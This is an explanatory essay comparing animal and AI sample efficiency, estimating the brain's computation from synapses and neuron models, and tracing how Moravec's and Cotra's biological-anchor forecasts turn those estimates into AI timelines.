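# Animal learning as a benchmark for AI: sample efficiency, brain computation and AI timelines

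## What sample efficiency means and how it is counted

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance on a stated task. Researchers have compared honeybees with image classifiers, mice with game-playing programs, and children with language models, often to find out how much experience each needs. By most accounts, people and animals are much more sample-efficient than AI systems. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), puts the human advantage over current AI models somewhere between a thousandfold and a millionfold. Some readers take a gap of that size as a sign that AI still lacks something basic. Forecasters have also used the brain to estimate how much computation advanced AI will need. All of these comparisons and forecasts rely on counts that are harder to make than they seem.

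### Task, threshold and unit

The plainest formal definition comes from Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*. It concerns reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by acting and receiving rewards:

sample efficiency (task, score, algorithm) = 1 / (samples the algorithm needs to reach that score on that task)

An agent that reaches a given score after one million frames of a video game is twice as sample-efficient, at that score, as one that needs two million. One could also fix the number of frames and compare the scores. Dorner prefers to fix the score because ratios of sample counts have a clear meaning, while twice the points in a game may not mean twice the skill.

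The measured saving in samples depends a good deal on the target score. *HuMam* (2025) compares a new controller for a humanoid robot with an older baseline. To reach a total reward of 240, the new controller needed 15.8 million samples and the baseline needed 18.2 million, a saving of 13 percent. In the same comparison, reaching 260 took 20.2 million and 35.0 million samples, a saving of 42 percent.

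Measured sample efficiency depends just as much on the task. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on a fixed stock of 100 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its baseline method was about ten times as data-efficient as a reference recipe when measured by loss, the error in predicting text the models had not trained on. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the same baseline was 7.9 times as efficient on ARC-Easy (school science), 8.0 times on PIQA (everyday physical sense) and 13.4 times on SciQ (more science). These benchmark figures are uncertain because, where a learning curve is nearly flat, a small change in score corresponds to a large change in the estimated amount of data. On PIQA, the paper's new method scored 68.2 percent and the baseline 67.0, a difference of about one standard error, but this raised the efficiency figure from 8 to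 17.

Researchers also differ in what they count as a sample. Dorner counts frames. *BabyAI* (2018), a test bed for agents that follow instructions in a simple grid world, counts demonstrations or episodes, each of which may contain many actions. Language modellers count tokens, and animal experimenters count trials. There is no agreed way to convert between these units.

The choice of when to start counting can affect a estimate of sample efficiency more than anything else. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives a figure of about 20 hours of practice for a teenager learning to drive. But the teenager has also spent 16 years moving about in the world, which is about 93,000 hours at 16 waking hours a day. Including those hours raises the total by a factor of nearly 5,000.

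### Data, computation, energy and time

A learner can use little of one resource and a lot of another, as Dorner's figures for Atari video games show. In 2015, DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, which took 9.5 days. In 2019, MuZero trained on 20 billion frames in 12 hours. At 60 frames a second, DQN's total is about 39 days of play and MuZero's is more than ten years (Dorner's text gives 38.6 hours for DQN, evidently a slip for days). MuZero used a hundred times as much data but finished in a nineteenth of the time, because it trained on tens of specialised chips in parallel. These totals don't measure sample efficiency, since the two programs reached very different scores. Dorner also cites a MuZero result at only 200 million frames, with a median score 7.3 times the human reference level, so MuZero very probably learned more per frame too, although the raw totals suggest the opposite.

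Language modellers have built contests around the same distinction. The NanoGPT speedrun fixes the hardware (one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips) and the target loss, and the shortest training time wins. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the record fell from 45 minutes in June 2024 to under 3 minutes in May 2025. An automated research system lowered it to 95.2 seconds, according to *Aster* (2026). Most of the time saved reflects computation saved, according to *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, but time and computation can differ because adding a second machine can halve the time without reducing the number of operations.

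The Slowrun, the contest from which Mandal and colleagues took their setting, holds the data fixed instead. Their largest run went over the same 100 million tokens 960 times in total, processing 96 billion tokens, and reached 12.9 times the data efficiency of the reference recipe. By convention, these repeats do not count as new samples, and neither do the times an animal's brain replays the day's events.

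Computation can replace data to some extent. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the usual example from reinforcement learning. A model-free agent typically uses a sample once and discards it, while a model-based agent builds a predictive model of its surroundings and practises inside it. The model-based agent often needs fewer real samples if its predictions are good.

Training compute is the computation used to make a model learn, and inference compute is the computation used each time the trained model runs. Both are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A network stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running the model takes about two. Mandal and colleagues' model has 1.8 billion parameters, so one training pass over the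 text takes around 10^18 FLOP, and 960 passes take around 10^21.

Data efficiency can also increase the compute needed to run the trained model. The best 256-pass version averages the predictions of 128 saved copies of the model, so each prediction takes 128 runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) shows how to avoid some of this extra compute. A single model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83 percent of the group's advantage with an eighth of the inference compute. The paper also estimates that a standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the paper's best recipe, though that figure extrapolates a fitted curve to models of unlimited size.

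Energy use also depends on the hardware. A more efficient chip uses less electricity for the same training run, with the same number of samples and operations. A brain's low power consumption alone is therefore not evidence that it learns from little data.

### Where a learner's knowledge comes from

Before an animal begins learning an experimental task, evolution has shaped its genome, the genome has guided the growth of its brain, and the animal has had weeks or years of ordinary life.

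A modern AI model also has a history. Engineers first choose its architecture (the layout of the network) and its learning rule. Pretraining comes next and is by far the largest stage. The network starts with random parameters and adjusts them over a huge and varied body of data, for instance by predicting the next token of text. In fine-tuning, engineers continue the training on a smaller set of examples closer to the intended job. The last stage is in-context learning, in which a user puts a few worked examples into the model's input and the model applies the pattern to a new case, with no change to its parameters.

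The neuroscientist Anthony Zador points out that the word "learning" already assumes an answer to which of these stages correspond. Psychologists use it only for what happens within a lifetime, while engineers use it for every change to the parameters from a random start. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes two nested loops, with evolution as the outer loop and individual learning as the inner one, and argues that training a network has to accomplish what both loops do in animals. It suggests that supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, could equally be called "supervised evolution". As evidence, it cites abilities that animals have at birth or soon after, such as colts walking within hours and spiders being born ready to hunt.

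Patel disagrees, arguing that the human genome is too small to hold anything like the parameters of a pretrained model. On this view, evolution must have supplied something more like the settings and goals of the learning process, and the equivalent of parameter training happens after birth. Pretraining then corresponds to childhood, so its data should be included when comparing a model's data with a child's.

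Zador agrees that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections, and his arithmetic shows this better than Patel's. A human brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections. Specifying the target of one connection takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome's three billion letters, at two bits each, hold 6 × 10^9 bits, which is too few by a factor of about 600,000. Zador concludes that the genome carries rules for wiring, and that such rules can be both short and very valuable.

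Part of this disagreement comes from measuring two different things. Some people call evolution a vast pretraining run because it drew on data from the lives of quadrillions of individuals, while others call it a good choice of settings because it passed on less than a gigabyte. Simulations show at least that an evolutionary process can speed up later learning. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), networks that had first gone through a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds from the best performers, learned faster in ordinary training afterwards. How much of such a benefit a genome could encode is a separate question.

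In-context learning is also hard to match to a kind of animal learning. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) describes a simulated agent with three nested loops. In the outermost loop, evolution sets the agent's inborn connections and how readily each can change. In the middle loop, rewards alter the connections from one trial to the next. In the innermost loop, the network's temporary activity holds what it has just encountered within a trial. In-context learning works through temporary activity, like the innermost loop, but it serves the function of the middle loop, which is to learn a new task from examples. Its counterpart in an animal therefore depends on whether the comparison matches mechanisms or functions.

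### How experimenters test an animal

Experimenters can't explain a task to a mouse, so they use operant conditioning, rewarding the animal when it does the right thing, such as poking its nose into a port. They first let the animal get used to the apparatus and restrict its food or water so that it will work for a small reward. They then reward rough approximations of the behaviour and gradually require closer ones. This preparation can last for days, and a published trial count may leave it out. A programmer, by contrast, writes the goal directly into a neural network's training.

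In a two-alternative forced choice task, the animal must pick one of two options on every trial, such as the left port for vertical stripes and the right port for slanted ones. An animal that guesses is right 50 percent of the time on average, and it gets 16 or more right in a block of 20 trials about 0.6 percent of the time. Over fifty blocks, the chance of at least one such block is about one in four, so a careful experimenter requires two in a row before counting the task as learned.

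Matching to sample is more demanding. The animal is shown a sample, such as a blue disc, and is then rewarded for choosing the option that matches it. In the delayed version, the sample disappears before the choice, so the animal has to remember it. An animal could still succeed by rote, learning separately that blue goes with blue and yellow with yellow. Experimenters therefore add a transfer test with stimuli that did not appear in training, and they often withhold rewards during it so that the animal cannot learn the answers as it goes. Success on this test is evidence that the animal has learned a general rule, such as "choose the option that matches the sample".

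A learning curve plots the share of correct choices against the number of trials, and the sample count is the number of trials at which the curve crosses the chosen threshold. Group averages can mislead, because a smooth average may hide a sudden jump in each animal's performance. A thirsty mouse and a sated one may also know the same thing but perform differently. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) observes that anyone who trains animals has to fit the task to the species' natural behaviour and limits. The tasks with good animal learning curves are therefore, to some extent, tasks for which evolution had already prepared the animal.

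### One discrimination, counted four ways

Suppose a mouse and an image model both learn to tell vertical stripes from slanted ones, and both must reach 80 percent correct. In this invented example, the mouse needs 2,000 trials, while the model needs fine-tuning on 200 labelled images after pretraining on 10 million images of other things. The mouse has also had its eyes open for 90 days, awake 12 hours a day. At ten images a second, a rate chosen for convenience, that adds 38,880,000 images to the mouse's visual experience.

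| Where the count starts | Mouse | Model | Fewer samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial for both | 2,000 | 200 | Model, by a factor of 10 |
| First trial for the mouse, start of pretraining for the model | 2,000 | 10,000,200 | Mouse, by a factor of 5,000 |
| Birth for the mouse, start of pretraining for the model | 38,882,000 | 10,000,200 | Model, by a factor of about 4 |
| Birth for the mouse, first trial for the model | 38,882,000 | 200 | Model, by a factor of about 194,000 |

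The mouse and the model are the same in every row. The most lopsided results come from the two rows that count past experience for only one learner. Even when both learners' past experience is counted, the result depends on the assumed image rate. At one image a second, the mouse's total falls to about 3.9 million, and the mouse leads again by a factor of 2.6.

Which row to use depends on the question. A company that already has the pretrained model and wants to know how much data a new task will require should count from the first trial. Someone asking what it takes to produce a capable learner from nothing has to include pretraining, and should also include the mouse's early life unless there is a good reason to leave it out.

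Many published comparisons use a network with no pretraining. If such a network needs 50,000 labelled images to learn the stripes task, it looks 25 times less efficient than the mouse when we count only the mouse's 2,000 trials, and nearly 800 times more efficient when we count the mouse's whole life. The table leaves out evolution because there is no agreed way to convert hundreds of millions of years of births and deaths into a number of images. Part of that number would also count toward the model's total, since evolved brains designed its architecture and labelled its images.

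## How much a brain computes, and whether that tracks ability across species

To compare a brain's computation with a machine's, researchers have to express it in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts to estimate this figure for the human brain. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, where his colleague Ajeya Cotra used it in her forecast of advanced AI.

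Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. The minimum could be far lower than his estimate. He compares this to looking at an old steel bridge and working out how many bricks would be enough to do the same job, when a better design might need fewer. He doesn't assume that the brain does anything resembling floating-point arithmetic.

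### Counting spikes and synapses

A neuron fires by sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down its output fibre, which meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. Each spike that arrives at a synapse slightly raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. Carlsmith's main method, the "mechanistic method", counts these arrivals and estimates how much computation each one takes.

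The human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith assumes that each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses per second. Several older estimates used about 100 spikes per second for each synapse, which he considers too high because spikes use energy. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings can also overstate firing rates, since electrodes tend to pick up the active neurons.

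The simplest way to model a spike's arrival at a synapse is to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition, or 1 FLOP. Carlsmith's high estimate is 100 FLOP per arrival. This covers Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOP for the way a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves some room for whatever else the simple model omits. Modeling the synapses therefore takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

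A simulation must also calculate when each neuron fires, and the computation this takes depends on the neuron model. The simple units in artificial networks need about 1 FLOP per update, or 100 FLOP/s if they update every 10 milliseconds. A richer model by Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or around 10^4 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or around 10^6 FLOP/s. With roughly 10^11 neurons, the total again ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

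| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| **Synapses, FLOP/s** | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10,000 |
| Neurons | 10^11 | 10^11 | 1 |
| FLOP/s per neuron for firing | 10^2 | 10^6 | 10,000 |
| **Firing, FLOP/s** | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10,000 |

In Carlsmith's estimate, firing takes as much computation as the synapses do, even though there are thousands of synapses per neuron. This is because Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens once a second or less, but counts it for a neuron at every time step.

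Carlsmith allows up to another 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning, and judges that the brain's other signals, such as slowly diffusing chemicals, add little. Strictly, adding synapses, firing and learning together would triple both ends of the range, but he rounds this away and keeps 10^13 to 10^17. The agreement between the parts is weaker support than it looks because, as he points out, he didn't analyse them independently. He started from 1 FLOP per spike and then checked how much a margin above that would cover.

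Most of the spread comes from choices about how much biological detail to include. Knowing the exact number of synapses and spikes would narrow the synaptic estimate from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100. The spread in the estimate for neuron firing comes entirely from the choice of neuron model. The range also assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Updating every synapse every millisecond would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at 1 FLOP per update.

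Carlsmith considers three other methods. The functional method scales up from a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do. Hans Moravec, for instance, estimated 10^9 calculations per second for the retina and 10^14 for the whole brain. The limit method combines the brain's power supply of about 20 watts with the least energy that physics allows for erasing information, and gives a ceiling of around 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. The communication method works from how fast signals move around the brain, and one version, by the research group AI Impacts, gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives the functional estimates less weight and did not vet the communication ones. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the brain's tasks, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that they require more than 10^21.

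### How much work one neuron does

Beniaguev, Segev and London raised the main challenge to this kind of counting in work first released in 2019 and published in 2021. They fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed simulation of one large neuron from the cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. Good predictions required a network of five to eight layers. The seven-layer version that Carlsmith discusses explained 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage. The difficulty came mostly from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, because a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough when the researchers removed that receptor's effect.

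Carlsmith worked out how much computation this would take. The first layer needs about 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps per simulated millisecond and the other six need 3.4 million combined, for a total of roughly 10 million. At two FLOP per step, one neuron takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Simulating 10^11 neurons takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his range.

Multiplying by every neuron in the brain overestimates the total, though, because about 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and most of those are small cells with comparatively few synapses. If only the other 17 billion or so each needed a seven-layer network to model them, the total would be about 3 × 10^20, which is still thousands of times higher than Carlsmith's upper figure.

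The amount of computation per neuron may also differ between species. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) compared artificial neural networks trained to imitate human and rat neurons from the upper layers of the cortex. At every depth tested, the networks imitated the human neuron less accurately than the rat neuron. If the human neuron's extra complexity matters to what it does, comparing neuron counts alone understates how much more a human brain computes than a rat's.

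But a neuron can be hard to imitate without doing useful work. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but couldn't be used to run the supercomputer's other programs. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their network as an upper limit, since a smaller one might do as well. They also suggested a good test, which is to teach a real neuron a task that such a network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, used an easier task and a detailed simulation of the same type of neuron. They trained the simulated cell to act as a perceptron, the simplest kind of artificial neuron, and sort up to 2,000 patterns into two classes. It could do the task, but so can a perceptron, so the experiment isn't evidence that the neuron uses its extra complexity.

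Counting a system's parts can greatly overestimate how much it computes. Carlsmith shows this by applying his own method to the V100, a graphics chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count 1 FLOP per transistor per tick and arrive at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip's real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, 200,000 times lower. We can't infer from this how much to lower an estimate for the brain, and counting parts can also give too low an estimate if it misses something the brain relies on.

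Simpler neuron models have also had some success. Poirazi and colleagues explained 94 percent of the variance in another detailed neuron model with a network of only two layers. Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted a neuron's voltage with over 90 percent accuracy using a single nonlinear step, though their inputs resembled those in a living animal, while Beniaguev and colleagues used random ones. The studies tested different cells and required different levels of precision, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that the seven-layer network is partly reproducing behaviour that realistic inputs rarely trigger.

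Anatomy offers another argument for the same conclusion. A neuron receives its inputs through branching dendrites, where much of the suspected extra computation happens. Carlsmith imagines a neuron with 1,000 inputs. Adding them up and applying one nonlinear function takes 1,010 FLOP, if the function takes 10. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, raises the total to only 1,120. Even a separate function for every input would multiply the total by no more than about 11. These figures assume that the neuron computes only when needed. If the branches must be recalculated every millisecond, having 100 or 1,000 of them could multiply the required computation by roughly that number.

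Whole circuits can also tolerate a lot of variation in their parts. In crabs and lobsters, about 30 neurons in the stomach produce a steady rhythm that drives the stomach's muscles. Researchers simulated over 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different settings could produce much the same rhythm. Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, cautions that its biological details help it move smoothly between ways of working, which most models fail to capture.

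On balance, the single-neuron result is a good reason to keep some probability on very high estimates of the brain's computation, but not to make them the central estimate. It would be much stronger evidence if someone showed that a neuron can learn what the seven-layer network that imitates it can learn.

### Neuron counts across species

If every neuron took the same amount of computation to simulate, a brain's total computation would be proportional to its number of neurons. Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated in 2009 that the adult male human brain has 86 billion neurons, give or take 8 billion. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives around 100,000 for the fruit fly, 340,000 for the housefly, about 810,000 for a worker honeybee and 1.2 million for a cockroach. The smallest wasps have brains of 10,000 cells or fewer and can still fly,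 mate and find hosts for their eggs.

Neuron counts are a poor guide to ability even among insects. A cockroach has about 50 percent more neurons than a worker honeybee, yet the honeybee is the insect researchers usually cite for its mental feats. Male honeybees (drones) have about 1,150,000 neurons, 40 percent more than workers, but the workers do the colony's foraging.

Brain size varies as much as twofold among normal people, and nobody thinks the largest brains can do twice as much as the smallest. Neuron counts are also hard to interpret, because the cerebellum holds about 80 percent of the brain's neurons in about 10 percent of its mass. Some of the few people born without a cerebellum have only mild intellectual difficulties, although others are severely affected. Surgeons have also treated severe epilepsy by removing or disconnecting one hemisphere. In a study that Carlsmith cites,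 IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 patients tested before and after surgery. The diseased hemisphere may not have been contributing much before the surgery, so this is weaker evidence about healthy brains.

Enough computing power also doesn't guarantee that a simulation will behave like the animal. At 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron, the worm's 302 neurons would need only about 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, which a cheap computer can easily supply. Biologists have had a map of the worm's wiring since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report no one had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

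### Self-control in mammals and birds

Giving many species the same task is a better way to test the link between brains and ability. MacLean and colleagues did this in 2014 with 567 animals from 36 species, using two tests of whether an animal can hold back a tempting but useless movement.

In the A-not-B task, the animal learns to find food under one particular cup out of three, and then watches the experimenter move the food to another cup. An animal that goes back to the old cup fails. In the cylinder task, the animal first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and an animal that reaches straight for the visible food bumps into the wall.

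Absolute brain volume best predicted the species' scores, and social group size did not strongly predict them. *The comparative science of "self-control"*, which describes the study, praises the dataset's size but objects to using the data to explain how self-control evolved. Resisting the urge to reach for something is a fairly modest skill. Animals seem to find it much harder to refuse a small reward now for a larger one later, which many researchers regard as true self-control.

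*Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 reanalysis, compared each animal group's A-not-B scores with chance, which is 33.3 percent with three cups. Only the anthropoids (monkeys and apes) scored significantly above chance. The paper also cites MacLean and colleagues' own finding that, after allowing for shared ancestry, brain size was significantly related to inhibition in anthropoids (p < 0.01) but not in other mammals (p = 0.71). The headline result for 36 species therefore depends heavily on one branch of the primates. The lack of a relationship elsewhere is uncertain, because the A-not-B comparison appears to include only about a dozen species outside the anthropoids, three of them birds. The p-values also don't measure how strong the relationship is.

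Birds are the bigger problem for using brain volume to predict ability across species. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, found that these three members of the crow family matched great apes on tests of self-regulation, despite their much smaller brains. Within the birds, absolute brain size did predict scores, as Chappell (2016) notes in *Bird brains*. A bigger brain may therefore go with better performance among related species, but distantly related groups perform very differently at the same brain volume.

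Brain volume is also the wrong quantity for estimating computation, since Carlsmith's method counts neurons and synapses. Birds pack their neurons more tightly than primates do, so a crow's brain has more of them than its size suggests. Part of the surprise might disappear if researchers compared neuron counts instead. They would also have to decide which neurons to count, because the cerebellum holds a huge share of the neurons in a human brain.

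*Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017) questioned whether the cylinder task measures what it should, because parrots do poorly with the transparent tube even though they are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (2018) reported that a much smaller bird performed well. If the task can rank parrots low and a small songbird high, its scores are an unreliable measure of general ability, and a correlation between those scores and brain size is weak evidence that brain size tracks general ability.

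### What larger brains are for

*Are bigger brains better?* (Chittka and Niven, 2009) argues that brain size has less to do with mental ability than people generally assume. Large animals need larger neurons for physical reasons, and much of the additional tissue repeats circuits that smaller brains already have. This repetition gives an animal sharper senses, more parallel processing and more storage, but in Chittka and Niven's view it seldom produces a new kind of behaviour. They suggest that how circuits divide up work and connect to each other may matter more than size. They cite models in which very few neurons are enough for insect abilities such as telling small numbers apart or sorting objects into something like categories.

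Lihoreau, Latty and Chittka (2012) similarly argue in *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* that some of the main innovations in social insects' behaviour may have needed only small adjustments to existing neural circuits, so evolution could have favoured more specialised brains over bigger ones.

This is a difficulty for a method that adds up spikes, because ten copies of a circuit use ten times as many FLOP/s as one, whether they make a new skill possible or just sharpen the picture. On Chittka and Niven's account, much of the difference in computation between a bee and a whale would go to precision and storage, which could still matter a great deal on a task that depends on fine detail or a large memory.

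Brain size does seem to matter somewhat among closely related species. *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* (2021) reports one such case, and points out that brain size varies substantially between species even after researchers allow for body size, which is hard to square with the view that big brains mostly serve big bodies. Neural tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain, so animals with more of it than their bodies require presumably benefit from it.

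Both findings can be true. Bees share a body plan and much of their wiring, so extra neurons may add to a system that works in roughly the same way across bees. A crow and a monkey differ in so many other ways that neuron count, or the FLOP/s calculated from it, leaves a lot about their abilities unexplained.

Comparing a machine with an animal is uncertain both because Carlsmith's range is wide and because species with similar neuron counts may differ in ability. Suppose a program needs 10^9 FLOP/s to match a fruit fly at some task. By Carlsmith's method, working out when the fly's 100,000 neurons fire would take between 10^7 and 10^11 FLOP/s, so the program might be using a hundred times as much computation as the fly or a hundredth as much. Agreement on how much computation each neuron requires would settle that, but another insect with as many neurons might do far better or far worse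 at the same task, and the program would then look less or more impressive. Testing several species with similar neuron counts would at least show how much the comparison depends on the choice of animal.

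## How forecasts turn brain estimates into dates for advanced AI

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose retina estimate Carlsmith cites, made the best-known early forecasts based on brain estimates. He started with the retina because robot vision programs already did part of its job, detecting edges and movement. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that the retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each one. Matching the retina would therefore take 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10^14. In an earlier book, *Mind Children* (1988), he had used a factor of only 10,000, which gave 10^13.

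To get a date, Moravec extended the trend in how much computing power a dollar buys. In 1988 he expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. In 1998, with a target ten times higher, he expected suitable hardware for humanlike robots in the 2020s. His book *Robot*, from around the same time, set out a ladder of machines at the level of different animals:

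| Year | Level | Instructions per second | What the robot can newly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Lizard | A few times 10^9 | Varied chores, by following its programs |
| 2020 | Mouse | 10^11 | Learn from rewards and punishments |
| 2030 | Monkey | A few times 10^12 | Rehearse actions in an internal model of the world |
| 2040 | Human | 10^14 | Reason |

The hardware dates held up well. By 2017 a graphics card costing under $1,000 could do about 10^13 FLOP/s, meeting the 1988 target 13 years early, and the V100 chip, released the same year at around $10,000, could do 10^14. An instruction and a FLOP aren't quite the same, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain. The dates for robots were much less accurate. The household robots of 2010 mostly vacuumed floors, and in 2020 nobody sold a general-purpose one that could learn its chores by reward. Machines also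 gained abilities in a different order than predicted, since programs could write essays and prove theorems before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen.

Moravec estimated only the computing power needed to run a brain-sized program. Scott Alexander's essay *Bio Anchors* recounts the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that Moravec was wrong to ignore training. Yudkowsky thinks training should be compared to something between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and a human childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can out of its experience.

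*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when a project will be able to afford the computation to train a single model that could be transformative. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra estimates how much computation the model would need to run, then how much it would take to train with the methods of 2020, and finally when someone could pay for that training. She bases the forecast on biological anchors, which are quantities taken from biology, such as the computation a human brain does over a lifetime.

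### The size of the model

Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, based on Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, and she raises it tenfold to 10^16 for a transformative model. Strictly, her unit is FLOP per subjective second, where a subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A language model processes about three or four words in a subjective second. A model that uses a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but also processes data a thousand times as fast as a person therefore counts as the same size as the brain.

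The tenfold increase amounts to an assumption about the brain-to-model ratio, which is the computation a machine needs for a task divided by the computation an animal brain uses for the same task. A ratio of 10 means human engineers' designs are ten times less efficient than evolution's. Cotra based the assumption partly on comparisons with animals. For example, if a vision model needed a thousand times as much computation as a bee's brain to see about as well as a bee, the ratio for vision would be 1,000.

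She judged that vision models were about as capable as bees on visual tasks. She also compared a honeybee with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, and thought that the two used similar amounts of computation and were about equally impressive. Both judgements were informal. The second comparison can't be turned into a measured ratio, because bees and AlphaStar have no task in common. Whether they match in size also depends on what one counts, since AlphaStar has roughly 10^8 parameters, about a tenth of the number of synapses in a honeybee's brain. The first comparison could be tested by experiment, as Shor later did.

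In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky points to another attempt. Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, looked for the most impressive things honeybees can do and concluded that AI systems could probably do them too. That is some evidence against a very high ratio, but a list of separate abilities doesn't show how much computation one machine would need to have them all.

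The comparison with mice is even looser. Karnofsky describes the language model GPT-3 as a bit smaller than a mouse brain. Cotra writes that her framework implies the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she says isn't obviously inconsistent with what people observed. But GPT-3 could write passable English and a mouse can navigate a barn, and these abilities are so different that it's hard to say what observation would have been inconsistent. For several species, her evidence of what the animals can learn is a link to an online video.

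Rough comparisons can still rule out extreme values, though they can't distinguish a ratio of 10 from a ratio of 1 or 100. For example, if a transformative model needed only one ten-billionth of the training compute she estimated, the models of 2020 should have been as capable as primates or large birds, and they clearly weren't.

Cotra also drew on a brief investigation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human versions tended to be 10 to 1,000 times worse in energy use and 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in manufacturing cost. Cotra treats running a model as similar to energy use, so her factor of ten is at the favourable end of Christiano's energy range.

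She also estimates the model's number of parameters from its computation. In typical networks, each parameter is used in 1 to 100 FLOP per input, and she expects a model working at human speed to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. (People speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second.) A model running at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would then have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She settles on about 3 × 10^14, which is within Carlsmith's range for the number of synapses in the brain.

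### Effective horizon length

For most of her anchors, Cotra calculates training compute with one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of samples the model has to learn from. In her worked example, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many samples. H, which she calls the effective horizon length, is the length of one sample in subjective seconds.

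AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her definition of effective horizon length, which is how much data a model must process, on average, before it is possible to tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. When a model predicts the next word, feedback comes almost at once. If the only feedback on a model that manages a company were the profit at the end of the year, its horizon could be a year. Doubling the horizon doubles the training data, and therefore the computation, if everything else stays the same.

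METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the similar term "time horizon" for a different quantity. Its researcher David Rein explains in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that METR measures how long tasks take people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This describes a trained model's performance, while effective horizon length describes the training problem. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, could win matches that lasted about 20 minutes even though its training used a horizon of about two minutes. A model trained with a very short effective horizon may therefore have a long METR time horizon.

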